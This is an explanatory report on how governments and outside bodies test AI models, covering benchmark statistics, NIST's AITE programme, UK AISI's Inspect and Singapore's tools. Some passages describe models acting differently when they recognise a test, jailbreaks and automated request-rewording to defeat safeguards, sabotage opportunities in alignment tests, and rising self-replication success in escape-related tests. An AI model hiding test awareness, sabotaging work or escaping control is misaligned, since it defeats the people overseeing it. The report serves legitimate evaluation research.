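# Government and third-party evaluation platforms for AI models

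## What AI evaluation platforms are, who runs them and how a score is made

An AI evaluation platform is the software, data, rules and staff that an organisation uses to test AI models and report the results. Developers test their own models and publish many of the scores at release. A growing number of outside bodies now test the same models: standards agencies, government security institutes, non-profit assessors, industry consortia, commercial ranking sites and regulators. Most are third-party evaluators, meaning they neither built the model nor plan to buy it. Their results go to companies choosing a model, developers deciding whether to release one, and ministries worried about cyberattacks. Most of these decisions draw on a score at some point.

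### From a task to a score

Much outside testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide starts before any model runs, with the purpose of the test and the "measurement construct", which is the particular ability the evaluator wants to measure. "Answering graduate-level science questions" is one such construct, but "intelligence" is too vague to be useful.

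SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The software around a model during a test, called a harness, supplies the prompt and the tools, sets a budget, and runs and grades the work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. The model then writes a change to the code, and the harness runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

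Harnesses differ even when the benchmark has the same name. The *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Epoch AI, an outside research group, covers only the 484 problems that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure, and Epoch substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026. So two published scores on "SWE-bench Verified" may come from different problems and different software.

A program can easily grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. Free text is harder to grade because two correct answers can share almost no words, and the best automatic tools for recognising that they mean the same thing are language models. Evaluators therefore often use one model to grade another against a rubric, a written list of what each mark requires, and check a sample of the grades against human judgement. Graders written as ordinary code also make mistakes. OpenAI found a SWE-bench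 Verified task whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

A model's results also vary from run to run. Evaluators usually allow several attempts at each task and must choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model solves a task in half of its attempts. Its average score over five attempts would be about 50%. Pass@5 gives credit if at least one of five attempts succeeds, so the model's chance of credit would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The average describes what a user can expect from a single request, while pass@5 better reflects the chances of an attacker who can keep trying.

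### How certain a score is

Suppose a model solves 160 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, a score of 80%. A different 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly higher or lower score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random draw from a large unseen pool and estimates the standard error, the typical size of this variation, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), about 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 80% ± 5.5 points, or 74.5% to 85.5%.

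The "95%" means that if an evaluator drew many sets of 200 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate lies inside this particular interval.

This formula is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true answers and found that, with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For 20 correct out of 20, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The paper recommends, among other methods, the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. For 160 out of 200, it gives 73.9% to 85.0%, which is close to the first formula's result. For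 20 out of 20, it gives roughly 84% to 100%. Small tests are common because tasks that need expert authors are expensive to write.

Comparisons between models are less certain than single scores. If a second model solves 152 of the same 200 tasks (76%) and the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the first model's 4-point lead has an interval from about −4 to +12. Comparing the models task by task narrows the interval, since both tend to find the same tasks hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it is about −2 to +10, which still includes zero. A ranking would put the first model on top, but the evidence would not support that order. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many tasks, and reducing the original ±5.5 points to ±2 would take about 1,540 tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for evaluators, notes that a 2-point gap is frequently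 within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

Tasks that come in groups carry less information than the same number of independent tasks. A reading test may have many questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets all of them wrong. When Miller corrected for this on one such test, the standard error tripled.

Evaluators also have to state what a score refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact tasks in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider pool of similar tasks. The interval worked out above is for generalized accuracy. The distinction matters because two models can differ reliably on the fixed set of tasks while the evidence about the wider pool remains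 inconclusive. An interval for either kind of accuracy does not account for a faulty grader or for answers that leaked before the test.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The 160 successes are evidence of capability, meaning what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A success is fairly direct evidence of competence, but a failure may only be the result of a poor prompt.

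Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, which researchers call its propensities. These can easily differ from what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. A single report may cover both kinds of test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, compares several models on a virology test, where the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% (with a margin of 8.3 points) against 22% for human experts. The report also tests honesty by looking for answers that contradict what the coding model has learned. Evaluation awareness is a particular difficulty for behavioural tests, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test, and it may recognise one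 without saying so.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A safeguard test measures how hard they are to defeat by having the evaluator play the attacker, a practice called red-teaming. A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it counts as a failure and hides what the model could have done. A capability score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports whether the safeguards were on.

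Evaluators run human uplift studies to measure what a person achieves with the model's help, which none of these tests measures. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes them as comparing what bad actors could do with an advanced AI system to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search.

### Who has seen the questions, and how hard the tester tried

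Anyone can download a public benchmark, rerun it and look for mistakes in it, but its questions, or close copies of them, can also end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short snippet from one SWE-bench Verified task, the model produced the exact human-written fix. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

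Held-out data are tasks that the benchmark's maker does not publish. This prevents accidental copying from the web, but if the evaluator tests a model through the developer's online service, the questions still pass through the developer's computers. Sequestered data never leave the evaluator. The developer hands over the model, and the evaluator runs it in a closed environment. NIST (2026) chose this design for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary testing programme. However, outsiders cannot inspect the questions, so they must trust the evaluator to have written good ones.

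Weak elicitation lowers scores, whereas contamination raises them. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several attempts, or a program that guides the model through a long task in steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Scores also depend a good deal on how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the test allows. *More compute, more capability* reports that when UK AISI raised the limit on narrow cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of task that the best models could complete four times out of five rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours of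 a skilled human's working time.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises can also end up fitting them to the quirks of the test. The usual remedy is to tune the prompts on some of the tasks and report results only from the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, as a rule of thumb. On a 200-task benchmark that leaves 40 to 60 tasks, and with 50 tasks an 80% score has a margin of error of about ±11 points. Keeping more tasks for the final score makes it more precise but leaves fewer for tuning the prompts.

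### Evaluation, audit, certification and compliance

An evaluation produces a measurement and does not need a pass mark. The UK institute did not intend its early tests to label models "safe" or "unsafe", according to techUK (2024), a technology trade association, and developers still decided whether to release their models.

An audit checks a developer's claims, practices or models against stated criteria and ends in a written opinion. Given the 80% score, an auditor might check that the developer ran the test it described, used the model it released, and acted on the result as its own policy required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, with graded levels of assurance.

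Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. It spares the buyer from reading the evidence, but it needs a threshold, and a noisy score can put a model on the wrong side of it. If a standard required 75%, the model with 160 correct answers would pass, although its interval extends down to 74.5%.

A legal compliance check establishes whether a developer has met a duty in law. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice or by other means. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that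 developers who follow the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code also requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" in testing, as cited in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer could comply despite an alarming capability score if it had reduced the resulting risk to an acceptable level, and could breach its duties with a harmless model that it never properly assessed.

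### Who runs the tests

The table lists one example of each kind of operator. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that maintains shared benchmarks, and Arena is a ranking site that began as the research project Chatbot Arena.

| Kind of operator | Example | What it tests | Who pays | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | NIST (AITE) | Image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety | US government | Yes, on a leaderboard with margins of error |
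| Government security institute | UK AISI | Dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack, and safeguards | UK government | In part |
| Non-profit assessor | Vector Institute, Canada | General ability, coding and safety | Public grants and company sponsors | Yes, with the code |
| Industry consortium | MLCommons | Answers to hazardous prompts, among other things | Members and grants | Grades yes, all prompts no |
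| Commercial ranking site | Arena | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | Investors and customers | Rankings yes, all votes no |
| Regulator | European Commission | Whether developers meet their duties under the AI Act | EU budget | Mostly not |

The kinds of platform overlap. NIST runs AITE and also houses the US government's model-testing office. That office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Evaluators may also test models from their own sponsors. The Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) ran 16 benchmarks on 11 models, including one from Cohere, a sponsor of the institute. Vector published its code and results, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun the tests.

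### Five views and four questions

These institutions reflect five views of what outside testing is for. The first is that governments should supply free tools and neutral tests, which developers may use or ignore. The second is that governments should test the strongest models themselves, because some of the dangers concern national security. The third is that public rankings run outside government should let buyers and researchers compare models. The fourth is that independent assessors should have private access, so they can examine what ordinary users never see. The fifth and most demanding is that testing should be a legal duty, with a supervisor and penalties to enforce it.

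They disagree on four questions: whether scores measure what people use them to show; whether the evaluators are independent, well run and open about their results; whether the results change what developers and governments do; and what legal requirements add to testing that developers already accept voluntarily.

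## The case for free tools and neutral tests that developers may use or ignore

NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital sector, give developers data, metrics, software and written advice for testing AI models. Most of this is free, and developers decide whether to use any of it.

Much of the argument for this arrangement is about cost. A good test needs experts to write the tasks, people to check the answers and engineers to build the software that runs it. If every company pays for its own test, the work is repeated and nobody can compare the scores. A government can pay once and give everyone the same test. It can also run the test as a neutral party, which a developer can't do when testing its own model.

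The argument for leaving the choice to developers is partly that AI products differ so much. In a draft plan for its AI measurement work, NIST wrote that it did not believe a single meaningful metric or method was possible, given the range of applications, settings and properties that people may want to measure. If so, a law requiring one particular test would suit many products poorly. NIST also has no regulatory power over AI developers, so it has to offer something they want.

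### A neutral test on hidden data

On 27 July, NIST (2026) announced AITE, its programme for testing models on sequestered data. Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it and other models perform on a growing number of datasets.

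The first role suits organisations whose data are too sensitive to publish. A laboratory with unpublished genetic data, for instance, could find out which model works best on them without building a test system or releasing the data. Developers get a test with little risk of contamination. NIST used hidden data in a 2019 evaluation of software that detects activities in video. It ran the participants' systems on its own hardware and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Participants could download a separate set of videos to develop their systems.

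Developers take a risk when they hand over a commercial model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is not secret but officials must handle under set rules. NIST wants the platform to eventually be secure enough for other agencies' operational data in the same category.

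The programme is still small. NIST plans four phases, without fixed dates:

- In the first phase, NIST accepts a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders.
- In the second, it accepts a few more, chosen to widen the range of subjects and evaluation techniques.
- The third phase is for growth in numbers.
- The fourth continues that growth and adapts the programme to new needs.

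The eventual aim is a fully automated service with hundreds of tests. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it picks datasets by how easy they are to add and how useful they would be.

Developers who submit a model can't keep the result private. NIST's *AITE Overview* states that the agency posts results for all submitted systems on a public leaderboard and names the organisations that submitted them. NIST adds that a result is not an endorsement by the agency or the US government, so a company can't present a good score as official approval. It also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because AITE uses so little data and so few tasks.

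Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as "focused on AI model safety analysis", but the first three tests all measure how well a model interprets images. A high score would be useful to a physicist or a geneticist, but it would provide very little evidence of whether the model was safe.

### What the first AITE scores mean

The evaluation period opened in August 2026, according to NIST's schedule. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one model, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column of the table gives the score, calculated from NIST's formulas, of a model that ignores the images and always returns the same answer.

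| Test | Trials | Score of Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.222 |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1 if normalised, 0.01 if not |

NIST computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which usually means drawing many new samples of the same size from the trials, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the score varies between them.

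**Quantum dots.** A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons, and researchers hope to build quantum computers from such dots. Operators tune a device by adjusting voltages and reading a diagram of its electrical response. In the test plan from NIST (2026), the model sees a small patch of such a diagram and gives three probabilities, for no dot, a single dot and a double dot. An algorithm based on the physics of the device produced the reference answers, and four experts checked them independently. The score is the mean squared error:

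score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (outputᵢⱼ − labelᵢⱼ)² / 3

Here i runs over the n images and j over the three states. Suppose the correct label is a single dot, written (0, 1, 0). A model that outputs (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) has squared errors of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.14, and dividing by 3 gives about 0.047. A model with no information about the image could output one third for each state. Its squared errors would be 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9, for a score of 0.222. If the label is uncertain, that model's score is lower.

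Example Model 1 scored 0.27, and its whole interval lies above 0.222. It would have done better by ignoring the images and giving every state equal probability. It may still have learned something from them, because squared error heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. If the labels are close to certain, a model that puts all its probability on one state scores 0 when it is right and 0.667 when it is wrong. Such a model would score 0.27 if it were wrong on about 40% of the images, so Example Model 1 could be picking the right state about 60% of the time but with far too much confidence. But if about 60% of the images show a double dot, a model that always answers "double dot" would get roughly the same score. The test plan doesn't give the share of each state, so the score alone can't show which explanation is correct.

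**Genome variants.** Software that reads a person's DNA compares it with a reference genome and lists the differences, called variants. Some of the listed variants are mistakes, and curators have to find them. NIST (2026) shows the model an image of sequencing data from a small region, with a text describing the supposed variants, and asks whether all of them are correct. The reference answers come from a highly accurate assembly that combines several sequencing technologies. The score averages two error rates:

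score = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

A miss means the model accepts a list containing a mistake, and a false alarm means it rejects a correct list. A model that always accepts has a miss rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0, for a score of 0.5. Always rejecting also scores 0.5, as does tossing a coin, on average. Example Model 1 scored 0.5606. With 10,000 trials, the interval is narrow and well above 0.5, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the result.

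NIST chose difficult regions of the genome for this test, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result either, because a model that finds the task impossible should score close to 0.5. Something biased this model towards the wrong answer, and reversing all of its answers would give a score of 0.4394. The model may have relied on a visual feature that is misleading in these regions, or the prompt or grading may be faulty. Finding the cause would require examining the individual answers.

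**Public safety events.** NIST (2026) gives the model three frames from a video, in order, and asks whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The videos are scripted, and most were shot from a distance. The score is a detection cost, which weights the two kinds of error differently. A missed event costs 1 and a false alarm costs 20, to reflect the time a dispatcher spends checking it. NIST also assumes that an event is taking place in 1% of cases:

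raw cost = 1 × 0.01 × P_miss + 20 × 0.99 × P_false alarm

Always answering "no" misses every event and costs 0.01. Always answering "yes" costs 19.8. NIST divides the raw cost by the cheaper of these two, 0.01, which gives the final metric:

normalised cost = P_miss + 1,980 × P_false alarm

On this scale, a system that always answers "no" scores 1. The published result is 0.0688, but NIST doesn't specify on its results page whether that is the raw or the normalised cost.

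The two readings lead to opposite conclusions. If the figure is normalised, the model did extremely well. There are at most 3,000 trials without an event, so a single false alarm would add at least 1,980/3,000, or 0.66, to the score. The model must therefore have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. If the figure is raw, the model did almost seven times worse than one that always answers "no", with a false alarm rate of 0.30% to 0.35%. The normalised cost is the final metric in the test plan, which favours the first reading, but it would be surprising for a model to raise no false alarms when it did worse than a constant answer on both of the other tests. NIST could resolve the ambiguity by labelling the figure as normalised or raw.

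The choice of weights matters at least as much. Common metrics make models comparable, but whoever sets the weights decides which errors matter. The plan gives no reason for making a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency, and a fire service might well prefer the reverse. Swapping the two costs would reduce the multiplier from 1,980 to 4.95. A system that missed 7% of events and raised false alarms in 1% of quiet scenes would then score about 0.12, compared with almost 20 under NIST's weights.

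These are weak objections to AITE as a programme, since NIST needed one model to show that the system works, and a test that today's models fail leaves room to record progress. But they do show that readers can learn little from a score alone. Printing beside each result the score a model would get by always giving the same answer would easily fix most of the problem.

### Inspect and the UK's shared tests

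AITE tests models where the hidden data is kept. UK AISI's Inspect, by contrast, is a free, open-source software framework that anyone can download to run tests on their own machines. The institute released it in May 2024.

An Inspect evaluation has four main parts. The dataset is a table of inputs and targets, such as exam questions with their correct answers. The solver determines how the model works on each input. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. A more complex one may add instructions, provide a command line and let the model work through many steps. The scorer compares the result with the target by matching text, running code or having a second model grade it. The log records the settings, messages, tool calls and scores.

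Keeping these parts separate makes it easier to change one thing at a time. An evaluator can compare two models fairly by running the same dataset, solver and scorer on both, changing only the model name in the settings. To see how much better prompting would help, the evaluator can change only the solver. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

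The log lets other people check the work. If a model fails a task, a reader can see from the transcript whether it gave a wrong answer, refused, ran out of budget, or gave a right answer that the scorer rejected. A final score of 62% doesn't show which of these happened.

UK AISI also maintains Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Contributors rewrite published benchmarks to run in Inspect, so evaluators don't have to rebuild them from the original papers. Epoch AI runs benchmarks with Inspect, and METR, a US non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has moved its own testing to it. Their choice of Inspect is probably the best evidence for the free-tools view, because both can write their own software and METR had already done so.

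The institute has since released an Engineering Playbook. The playbook was among the evaluation tools that members of the International Network showed one another in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Free software has weaknesses that AITE avoids. Most tests in a public collection are open to contamination. Whoever runs Inspect also owns the log, so a developer can delete a log of disappointing results without outsiders knowing.

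### Singapore's tools for companies that deploy AI

Singapore started earlier and designed its work for different users. Much of it is for companies that put AI into a product, such as a bank with a chatbot or a hospital that uses AI to summarise records, as well as for the developers of the underlying models.

IMDA launched AI Verify as a pilot in 2022. In 2023, it made the toolkit open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. The toolkit covers 11 principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. For some, the company answers questions about its processes and points to documents as evidence. For fairness, robustness and explainability, the software can run technical tests on the model. The original tests were for models that classify or predict, such as one that approves loans.

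Suppose such a model approves 90% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 80% in another. A fairness test would report the 10-point gap, and the company would have to decide whether it was acceptable and what to do about it. AI Verify sets no ethical standard and does not guarantee that a tested system is free of bias or risk. The company runs the toolkit on its own computers, so its data and model stay there, and it gets a report that it can show to customers or keep private.

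Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, does a similar job for large language models and products built on them. The developer connects a model or an application, picks benchmarks and receives a report of the scores. Moonshot also helps with red-teaming, for example by automatically rewording a harmful request in many ways to see whether any version gets past the safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names both Moonshot and Inspect as software that comes with many public benchmarks installed. Having these benchmarks installed could save a small company without evaluation staff weeks of work.

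A company still has to know what it wants to measure. The same guide refers readers to IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications, with the example of a hiring tool. An employer may care more about recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, or precision, the share of its picks who are strong. If 20 of 100 applicants are strong, a tool that picks 10 people, all of them strong, has 100% precision and 50% recall. A tool that picks 40 people, including all 20 strong ones, has 50% precision and 100% recall. Which tool is better depends on whether the employer thinks missing a strong candidate is worse than interviewing a weak one.

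IMDA and the foundation tried this approach on real products in the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that much of the effort went into deciding what to test, because the risks depended on the product and its users. Suitable test data rarely existed, so the testers had to create it, often with help from people who knew the business. They also found it useful to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. If a chatbot looks up a document and then summarises it, a wrong answer may come from either step, and each needs a different fix. The testers found language models useful as graders, but only with careful design and human checks.

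The pilot had no control group and its participants were volunteers, so it can't show that testing made the products safer. It does suggest which parts of testing need the most work, and this somewhat weakens the idea that governments can supply most of what a company needs. Software and public benchmarks are the easiest part to share, but what was missing was data and judgement about one particular product, which no central toolkit can contain. IMDA responded by turning the pilot into a standing Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025, where companies and testers can keep working through such cases together.

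### Written guidance from NIST

NIST publishes advice as well as tests. In January 2026 its model-testing center, then called CAISI, released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives its purpose as the "development and voluntary adoption" of consistent practices. The draft is meant mainly for technical staff at companies that build, deploy or test AI, but also for people who rely on evaluation reports when buying AI.

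The draft follows the steps of an evaluation in order. Evaluators first define what they want to know and choose benchmarks that fit. They then design the procedure, run it, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyze the results and write the report. A separate NIST publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more depth. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, considered the advice on internet access particularly consequential because a model that can search the web may find the answers. The draft also recommends benchmarks mainly for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. Benchmarks work less well where quality is a matter of opinion or where a person works alongside the model.

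Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's structure but argues that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats reliability as a side issue. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

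An evaluator who runs each task once would give about the same score to two agents that both succeed in 70% of attempts, even if one is more consistent. For example, the first agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Over five attempts at each task, the first would get 70% of the tasks right all five times, and the second only 0.7⁵ of them, or about 17%. A company could use the first agent safely by keeping it away from the tasks it can't do, but this wouldn't work for the second because it can fail on any task.

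In their comment, the Princeton researchers therefore ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators vary the wording of instructions, ask agents how confident they are and report how bad the failures were. They also endorse the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. Transcripts from a customer service benchmark showed them that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. Their evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks, and they call it preliminary. Repeated runs are cheap for short tasks, but five runs of a long agent task cost five times as much as one, and a small evaluator may have to choose between repeating tasks and adding new ones.

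A second draft, from August 2026, deals with whole AI systems in use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps an organisation build its own assessment for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In the assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", each related to something the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments until 6 October.

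Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. For example, an emergency call centre considering a video-monitoring system might first state its goal, perhaps to send help sooner without overloading its dispatchers. It would then choose measures, such as response time, missed events and alarms per shift, and build tests for them. After running the tests, some with real dispatchers, it would ask what the results support and what remains unknown, such as how the system performs at night.

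The framework has no list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, considers this a strength, because companies easily get into the habit of proving that they completed an assessment without asking whether they assessed the right risk. He cites the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

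If each organisation designs its own assessment, however, buyers can't compare vendors' results, and making that comparison possible was one of the main reasons for a government to supply tests. Vendors can also choose the measures on which their products look best. NIST's two projects partly make up for each other's weaknesses, so a careful buyer would want both. AITE allows comparison but has little relevance to a particular workplace, whereas TEVV-Athlon offers that relevance without the comparison.

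NIST has continued to add guidance of this kind. On 24 November 2026 it opened a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. The draft covers how to measure what people can achieve with a model's help. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

### Skipping the test, or hiding the result

The main objection to voluntary tools and tests is that the developers with the most to hide can avoid scrutiny. A company that expects a bad result need not submit its model to AITE, and one that has already had a bad result from Inspect or Moonshot need not disclose it. The published scores would then come mostly from models that did well, making the whole field look better than it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) holds that the high-stakes outputs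 of AI must not be accepted entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", but if developers can decline a test, the public still has to take a good deal on faith.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent benchmarks. On each one, the developer's model has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant lead by luck, under the usual test. The chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The developer could then publish only that result.

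Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that buyers learn something when a developer doesn't publish a score. Economists call this argument unravelling. Suppose model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, testing is free, and buyers know both facts. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume an average quality of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining models average 25, so developers above 25 then gain by publishing too, and so on until only the very worst models have no published score. If a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, the process stops earlier. A developer at quality t publishes when t − 10 is more than t/2, the average of those below it, so scores under 20 stay unpublished, and buyers know roughly how good those models are.

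The argument works only if buyers expect to see a score and notice when it is missing. AITE's leaderboard has only one anonymous example model, so a developer's absence from it is no reason for suspicion. That could change if large customers began to ask for AITE results before buying, which a government could encourage through its own purchasing without making the test compulsory for anyone else. NIST's rule that it posts every submitted result would then be valuable, because a developer could not take the test and hide a bad score. For now, the rule may discourage cautious developers from taking part.

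A better reply, at least for released models, is that outsiders can use free tools without the developer's cooperation. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it through Inspect and publish the log, so outside groups can fill in scores that the developer left out. If the model can be downloaded, they can run it on their own machines as often as they like. Shared tools make this checking much easier, and make it harder for a developer to blame an unwelcome result on strange software. Companies can use the same tools to collect evidence for any legal duties they have.

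Both replies are weaker for dangerous capabilities. Before release, outsiders can test a model only if its developer gives them access. Unravelling also depends on customers caring about the result, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help are usually not the model's customers. A buyer who wants a model that writes excellent code may not mind that it is also very good at breaking into other people's systems.

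## The case for governments testing the strongest models themselves

Supporters of government testing want the state to examine the strongest models itself, before release where possible, because they see voluntary tools as a weak check on dangerous capabilities.

Part of their argument is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which published recipes fail. Governments classify much of that knowledge, along with much of what their intelligence agencies know about breaking into networks. A tester without this knowledge might dismiss a dangerous answer because it looks ordinary, or worry about a useless one because it sounds technical.

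Supporters also think developers will show a government things they wouldn't show anyone else. A government can offer secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and it doesn't sell a rival model. It can also act on a bad result by warning hospitals, fixing its own networks or telling its allies, whereas a non-profit with the same result can do little more than inform the developer and perhaps the press.

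The argument from secrecy is weaker than it looks, because a government could share its secrets with cleared contractors and let them run the tests. Some published government tests also use public benchmarks, which need no secrets. The argument from public authority seems to me stronger than the argument from secrecy only in cyber defence, where even a few weeks' warning lets people fix their software.

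### What the UK institute tests

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its cyber tests are either narrow tasks or cyber ranges. Each narrow task checks one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the tasks span four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. UK AISI starts the model inside a small, undefended company network, so a range measures what an attacker could do after getting in.

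In chemistry and biology, the institute asks models expert questions, checks the experimental plans they write and studies whether novices do better laboratory work with a model's help. Its autonomy tests cover skills a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer. Safeguard testers look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's protections for many harmful requests. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, for example by giving it a chance to sabotage the work it was asked to do.

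UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of these results:

- **Cyber:** Models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of task they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.
- **Chemistry and biology:** Models first matched PhD-level experts on the institute's open-ended questions in 2024, and later beat the experts' score by up to 60%.
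- **Autonomy:** Success on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
- **Safeguards:** Testers found weaknesses in every system. For two models released six months apart, however, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

If the cyber trend held, models would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing eight-hour tasks in two years. But the trend depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. The sevenfold gain the institute got by raising the token limit equals almost two years of progress at the reported pace, so a trend measured with low token limits could badly understate what a patient attacker can do.

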